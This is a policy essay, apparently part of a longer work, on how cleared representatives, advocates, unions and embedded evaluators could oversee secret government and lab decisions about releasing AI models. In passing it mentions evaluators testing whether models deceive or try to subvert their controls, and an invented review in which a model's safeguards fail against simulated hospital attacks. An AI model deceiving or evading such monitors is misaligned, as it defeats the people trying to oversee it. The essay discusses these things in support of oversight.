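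An agreement could be useful without covering everything. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the bargain because breaking it would leave that side worse off. When the rewards for winning are high, however, the bargain works only for some sizes of gap between the rivals. It would also be politically difficult, since any proposal to share even a defensive form of Mythos with China would be toxic in Washington, according to the Cairo Review.

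The Cairo Review suggests starting with incident reports, the security of model weights, tests for dangerous capabilities, and advance notice of high-risk models. To give China advance notice of a release, the US government would first have to learn about the model from its developer. That disclosure is voluntary today but would probably become compulsory, and officials might keep the details secret for the sake of the negotiations. In that case, two governments would take over decisions that companies and one government make now. Most of the people who use the models live in neither country and would have no say in those decisions.

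Nuclear arms control shows that rivalry with another power does not have to mean control by a few. In 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and voters supported a freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum on it. These protesters and voters did not negotiate with the Soviet Union, and historians still disagree about how much they influenced President Reagan. But when he signed a treaty in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles, the text was public, inspectors from each country could visit the other's bases, and the Senate debated the treaty before consenting to it.

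Presidents can also make agreements without the Senate, and often do. An AI agreement would leave more room for public participation if Congress had to approve it, both governments published the limits, and Americans could still choose stricter rules for themselves. Chinese citizens would have far less chance to influence their government's side of the agreement. An agreement that slowed both countries down would at least give Americans the time that advocates of the race say they don't have, though Congress would still have to decide to use that time for consultation.

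## Whether participation can work where information is secret

Extra time for consultation does little good if officials can't tell people what the decision is about. The NSA's threshold for reviewing models is classified, the labs guard their training methods, and agencies run AI on networks that few outsiders can see. Publishing everything would help spies and hackers, so a few people would have to look at the secrets on everyone else's behalf. These cleared representatives would speak for the public or for workers and have permission to see classified information.

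Four questions help to judge any such arrangement:

1. Do the representatives see the information that matters?
2. Do they see it before the decision?
3. Can they bind or delay the decision?
4. Can they report to the people they represent?

Representatives need to learn about a model before its release, while they can still influence the decision, and they need to see the test results to judge whether to delay the release. They also need to report back to the people they represent, who otherwise can't judge or replace them. Reporting back is usually the hardest of these because a security clearance requires secrecy, but representatives can often give a partial report. They can say publicly that they objected, or that officials refused them a document, without revealing what the document says.

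### Congress's intelligence committees

The Senate set up its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations found that the CIA and FBI had spied on Americans. The law requires the executive to keep both committees "fully and currently informed". Before a covert operation, the president normally signs a written finding and sends it to them. In extraordinary circumstances the president can send it only to the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the two committees, eight people in all.

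The committees have sometimes learned of a programme far too late. The CIA began using harsh interrogation methods in August 2002 and told the Senate committee's leaders the following month. The other members learned of them only in September 2006, on the day President Bush announced the programme. The committee's staff later reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. In December 2014, after months of argument over redactions, the committee published a summary of about 500 pages. The full report, more than ten times as long, remains classified.

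Neither committee can veto an operation, but Congress can refuse to pay for it. In 1982 Edward Boland, who chaired the House committee, got Congress to forbid spending on the overthrow of Nicaragua's government, and Congress later tightened the ban. White House staff kept the Nicaraguan rebels supplied anyway, partly with profits from secret arms sales to Iran. The committees learned of the sales after a Lebanese magazine exposed them in 1986. Control over money gives Congress real power, but officials can evade it if they control what the committees know.

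Committee members have struggled most with reporting back to the public. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was interpreting the PATRIOT Act. Secrecy rules kept him from explaining further, so the public could do almost nothing with the warning. Voters found out what he meant two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents showing that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that collection in 2015.

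### Advocates in a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may carry out certain kinds of intelligence surveillance. Until 2015 its judges normally heard only the government's lawyers, and on that basis they approved the bulk collection of phone records. That year the USA FREEDOM Act required the court to keep a list of at least five outsiders, eligible for clearances, who could argue for privacy and civil liberties. When a case raises a new or significant question of law, the judge must appoint one of them or find that an appointment isn't appropriate.

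These advocates have won at least one important argument. In 2018 the court was reviewing the FBI's rules for searching messages collected under a programme aimed at foreigners abroad. They argued that the FBI was not keeping proper records of its searches for Americans' messages. The judge agreed and refused to approve the rules as written. The government appealed, lost in July 2019 and changed the rules. An advocate had also criticised the FBI's searches in 2015, but the judge in that case approved them.

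Before the court rules, the advocates see the material the judge considers relevant. They can't appeal, and they take part in a small fraction of cases. The court received 352 applications in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 to require advocates in more kinds of case and give them fuller access to documents, but the bill never became law.

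The public can check some of this. The government must publish the name of every advocate the court appoints and the number of times judges found an appointment inappropriate, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The judges' reasons are sent to the intelligence and judiciary committees but not posted on the public website, according to PolicyRisk. The FBI decisions became public in October 2019, about a year after the first ruling.

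A similar advocate could help in reviews of AI models by challenging the government's case in closed proceedings. But the advocate would need someone independent to persuade. The surveillance court has a judge who can refuse the government, whereas the department that issued the order against Fable 5 also defended it.

In British courts, special advocates can see the government's secret case against a person, but afterwards they need permission to discuss it with that person. In 2009 the House of Lords held that the government must tell people under control orders enough about the allegations for them to instruct their advocates. Lawyers call this summary a "gist". A lab whose model had failed a classified test could be given a similar summary, such as the kind of attack involved and how far the model exceeded the limit.

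### Unions at nuclear weapons sites

Unions have represented workers in the US nuclear weapons programme since 1946. During the war, the army had asked the National Labor Relations Board not to process union petitions there. The army relented for the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. An examiner with security clearance made a study on site, and company and union representatives, who also had clearance, then appeared before the board at secret hearings. By September 1948 the board could hold these hearings in public. If someone thought a secret was relevant, the examiner discussed it with them privately and looked for an unclassified way to make the point. The board decided its cases without any classified material entering the open hearings.

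Strikes were harder to reconcile with the programme. In 1948 workers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory nearly went on strike over pay and conditions. President Truman declared in an order, *Creating a Board of Inquiry to Report on a Labor Dispute* (Truman Library), that a stoppage would "imperil the national safety". A court ordered both sides to keep things as they were for 80 days. By the end of that period, the workers had voted overwhelmingly against the employer's offer, and national union leaders had to persuade them not to strike.

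A commission of three labour experts proposed a standing alternative in April 1949. The Atomic Energy Labor Relations Panel would have three impartial members, chosen by the president from the Atomic Energy Commission's nominations. The panel could step in only after bargaining and conciliation had failed, and its recommendations were not compulsory, according to a note from the Truman Library (1949). In *Statement by the President Upon Appointing William H. Davis as Chairman*, Truman (1949) quoted the further condition that the dispute had to threaten an essential part of the programme.

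Unions and employers also made promises to the commission that applied while the panel was handling a dispute. The union would not strike, even though striking was the workers' main source of pressure, and the employer would not change working conditions.

The panel handled 20 disputes in its first 18 months and made formal recommendations in only six. Most of the others ended in mediation or more bargaining. Operating staff stopped work three times in that period, always briefly or in small numbers. By May 1956 a successor panel was doing similar work. In *Memorandum on the Atomic Energy Labor-Management Relations Panel*, Eisenhower (1956) described the parties' use of it as voluntary.

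Secrecy still weakened the unions. Their professional negotiators often lacked clearances, so employees sometimes had to discuss sensitive matters with managers without them. The unions objected to losing their most experienced people from these discussions. The commission would not bargain over its security rules, and it barred two unions because it suspected that some of their leaders were Communists, Time reported.

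Workers also never bargained over what the programme built. A panel helped settle their wages, but they had no say when Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after a secret debate among officials, scientists and a few members of Congress.

Staff with security clearances have kept their unions since then. About 1,100 workers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles American nuclear weapons, went on strike for more than a month in 2015 over benefits. Staff at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes warheads for the Ministry of Defence, went on strike over pensions in 2016 and 2017.

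A union of scientists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California, campaigned publicly against the lie detector tests that Congress imposed after a spying scare in 1999. The Energy Department cut the tests back after a National Academies panel found them too inaccurate for screening staff. The union was not solely responsible for the change, but its members argued about security in public without revealing any secrets.

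### Evaluators inside the AI labs

AI companies have begun to let outsiders see some of their secrets. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee. He compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the non-profit evaluator METR had started work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so evaluators would see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports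 that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their conclusions.

METR had already been studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and time with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

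This work revealed a disagreement that outsiders could not have found themselves. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, the company thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

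Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether they affected its conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

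People can rely on an accountant's opinion without seeing a company's books because accountants largely agree on how to read them, but AI evaluators have no such agreement. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that researchers can't develop safety standards while they must rely on judgements they cannot inspect. Anthropic may have a genuine commercial reason for the redactions, but they prevent other experts from catching METR's mistakes.

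On 16 November, OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for disputes, conversations with employees and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

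Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for the pilot. Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing tests for behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can tell readers if the redactions affected its conclusions.

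Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, which is a serious gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, long before release. Transluce's full findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the people who hear about those models will be directors of the organisation that controls OpenAI.

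OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, says only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal chat. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

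Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and fairly concludes that the assessors are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily, but that the access falls short of Altman's promise.

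The table applies the four questions to these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sees what matters | Before the decision | Can bind or delay | Can report back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Usually, but sometimes only eight members | Often, but sometimes years late | Congress can refuse money | Vague warnings and redacted reports |
| Surveillance court advocates | What the judge considers relevant | Yes, in the cases they join | No, but the judge can refuse approval | Only through declassified rulings |
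| Atomic energy unions, with the 1949 panel | Enough to bargain over pay and conditions | Yes, on those subjects | Employers could not change conditions while the panel had the dispute | Yes; members voted on offers |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of it | Sometimes, since it can study unreleased models | No | Publishes conclusions, with redactions |
| OpenAI's assessors | Only within agreed limits | Sometimes, since some study training and internal use | No | Publish with redactions; Transluce can't report on internal-only models |

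### Why an evaluator is not a representative

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has too few staff, and some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic can also withdraw any authority it grants METR, whereas a bank supervisor's authority comes from law. Gyges is right about authority, but the charge that METR lacks independence is less convincing after November, when METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a warning threshold.

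METR has not claimed the role that its critics say it can't fill. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to suggest that it provided meaningful oversight or accountability.

Even a fully independent evaluator would not represent the people affected by a release. Evaluators answer factual questions, such as whether a monitor catches a deceptive model. Suppose an evaluator concluded that a release carried a 1% chance of a serious attack on hospitals. Patients, hospital staff and people who would benefit from the model might disagree about whether to accept that risk. The evaluator has no authority to choose for them, and they did not appoint the evaluator and cannot dismiss it.

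To become a representative, an evaluator would need a group of people who could choose and remove them, and a duty to find out what that group wanted. They would also need access that the company could not withdraw, some power to delay a decision, and a right to report back to the group. But people would have less trust in an evaluator's judgment of the facts if that evaluator also campaigned for hospital patients. It would be better to keep the two jobs separate and let representatives hire evaluators, as the residents in Arnstein's Philadelphia example hired their own planners.

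### What could be public, and who could see the rest

**Public rules with a classified annex** would limit how much needs to be secret. Congress already does this with intelligence spending. It passes a public bill, and members can read a classified annex in a secure room before they vote. A law on model reviews could publish who conducts them, how long they last, the grounds for stopping a release and the route of appeal. The annex would contain the test questions and perhaps the scores. Publishing the rest would answer much of RUSI's objection to secret criteria. Officials might move awkward rules into the annex, so the law should list what the annex may contain.

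**A citizens' panel that sets limits in advance** would not need to see any secrets. Open assemblies have shown that residents can discuss AI and agree on recommendations. Organisers could give a panel invented but realistic cases and ask how much danger justifies a delay. Similarly, a 1980 American law lets a judge give jurors an unclassified summary in place of a classified document if the defendant can still make substantially the same defence. The panel could not tell whether officials later applied its limits honestly, so someone with access to the secrets would have to check. It would also miss dangers nobody had thought to describe.

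**Cleared worker representatives with a right to escalate** could do part of that checking. Staff would elect a few colleagues, who could take a concern to the company's board, then to the reviewing officials and then to a committee of Congress, with a deadline for each reply. Transluce can already take disputes to OpenAI's executives and a board committee, but that route ends inside the organisation. Large German companies, including the arms manufacturer Rheinmetall, go further by giving employee representatives half the seats on their supervisory boards, although the shareholders' side has the casting vote. The employee representatives have to keep company secrets.

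Worker representatives would know the lab well, but they would not speak for the public. They might also hesitate to delay a release that would raise the value of their own shares.

**Protected disclosure to a legislature** exists for parts of the intelligence services. Under a 1998 law, an employee or contractor of an intelligence agency can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not forward the complaint, employees can go to the committees directly, provided they follow security instructions.

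The procedure can stall, as it did in 2019, when the acting director of national intelligence initially withheld a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The committees received it only after the inspector general told them it existed and the dispute became public. The law also doesn't cover many lab employees, because they work on commercial products rather than for an intelligence agency. A new law could cover anyone working on a model under government review and protect their disclosures to Congress even when the information is classified.

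**Publication after a fixed delay** would let everyone judge the decision. Google's security researchers normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. The Federal Reserve names the banks that borrow from its emergency lending window about two years after they borrow. Test results for an AI model could probably appear sooner, since better models replace it within months. Officials might need to keep test questions secret for longer if they still use them. The law should set the delay, because otherwise the officials who made the decision could choose when the public can examine it.

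Every extra person with access to secret information is another target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It found no sign that they had reached sensitive information but called both incidents near-misses. Representatives would therefore need secure equipment and premises, and most should read documents on site instead of receiving copies.

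### An illustration: one model in a 30-day review

*This example is an invented illustration. The lab, the model and all the figures are imaginary, and no current law provides for this procedure.*

A lab called Calder plans to give a model called Heron to selected partners the day after a 30-day government review ends. Eight months earlier, a citizens' panel recommended two limits, which Congress made law. No lab may release a model that reliably helps an untrained person break into hospital systems, and officials must publish their reasons if they hold a model for longer than the law allows.

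A classified annex turns the hospital rule into a test of 40 simulated attacks. A model fails if more than four attacks succeed. Congress appoints a public advocate to the review, and Calder's staff elect a worker representative. Both have security clearances. The advocate may stop the clock once, for seven days.

| When | Who can act | What they know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight months before | The citizens' panel | Unclassified scenarios | Recommend the limits |
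| Before day 1 | An embedded assessor | Calder's internal tests, within an agreed scope | Warn the company |
| Day 1 | Government testers and the advocate | Calder reports that 2 of 40 attacks succeeded | Begin the review and announce it publicly |
| Day 8 | The testers | 9 of 40 attacks succeed in long conversations | Tell Calder the gist |
| Day 10 | The worker representative | An engineer says managers knew that safeguards failed in long conversations | Demand a reply from the board within five days |
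| Day 15 | Calder's board | The engineer's account and the gist | Order a repair |
| Day 16 | A committee of Congress | The representative's complaint and the full test results | Question officials and managers in private |
| Day 24 | The testers | 4 of 40 attacks now succeed, but only half the tests used long conversations | Recommend release |
| Day 27 | The advocate | The result and its weakness | Stop the clock for seven days |
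| Day 34 | The testers and the commerce secretary | 3 of 40 attacks succeed, all tests using long conversations | Approve the release |
| Day 38 | The public | A summary, including the pause and the reason for it | Complain; ask legislators for a hearing |
| Six months later | The public and the citizens' panel | The scores and both sides' arguments | Judge whether officials respected the limits |

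The pause delays Heron's release by seven days, from day 31 to day 38. That is less than a tenth of the 93-day lead over the best open-weight Chinese model in early December. If more than four attacks had succeeded on day 34, the secretary could have held Heron back, but would have had to publish reasons.

The existing whistleblower procedure would probably have been too slow, even if it had covered the engineer. A complaint on day 10 could have stayed with the inspector general until day 24 and with the head of the agency until day 31, when Calder was due to release Heron. An assessor might have found the faulty safeguards earlier, but terms like Transluce's would have barred the assessor from publishing anything about a model still in internal use.

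The committee has the least formal power of the bodies that see the full results. It can't stop the release, and 15 days is far too little time to pass a law. Its questions still matter because officials know that the committee's members vote on their budget.

The example works only because an engineer speaks up, the representative passes the complaint on, and the advocate notices a weakness in the second test. A timid advocate would have accepted the result on day 24, and nobody outside would have found out for six months.

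### Captured or silenced

Critics of these arrangements expect cleared representatives to be captured or silenced. Representatives who depend on an agency for their information may come to think like its officials, just as the congressional committee on atomic energy came to champion the industry it oversaw. Those who resist may find, as Wyden and Jay Rockefeller did, that they can't explain their objections to anyone. Having a representative could then be worse than having none, because the government can claim that the public's own representative has seen the evidence.

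Officials can also threaten to take away a representative's clearance. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the reasons for denying a clearance. In 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, though a judge blocked the revocation that December.

Legislation could fix some of this. Members of Congress see classified information because of the office they hold, so the executive can't dismiss them by cancelling a clearance. The Supreme Court's 1988 ruling also allowed for Congress to set different rules, so a statute could give representatives fixed terms and let a judge review any attempt to remove them. Their pay and staff should come from Congress or the group they represent, not from the agency or the lab. Several representatives with different interests would be harder to capture than one.

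The law could also give representatives the right to always say in public that they asked for information, that officials refused it, that they objected, and how they voted. Apollo Research calls a similar right "meta-transparency", and OpenAI has agreed to it. METR used such a right to tell readers how much Anthropic had removed. If private companies can accept this in a voluntary contract, it should be possible in a government review too, unless even the review's existence is secret.

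An objection made without public evidence may still achieve as little as Wyden's warning did. It would carry more weight if everyone knew the evidence would be released on a fixed date, because officials who ignored a justified objection would expect to be embarrassed, and a representative who raised false alarms would lose credibility. Later release doesn't help much when the harm is irreversible, so the power to delay matters too.

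Representatives may sincerely come to agree with officials after years of briefings, and no rule can fully prevent this kind of capture. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the representatives had lost their independence or the secret evidence really supported the officials. If an advocate had approved fifty models in a row, the delayed publication of test results would at least let other experts check whether any should have failed.
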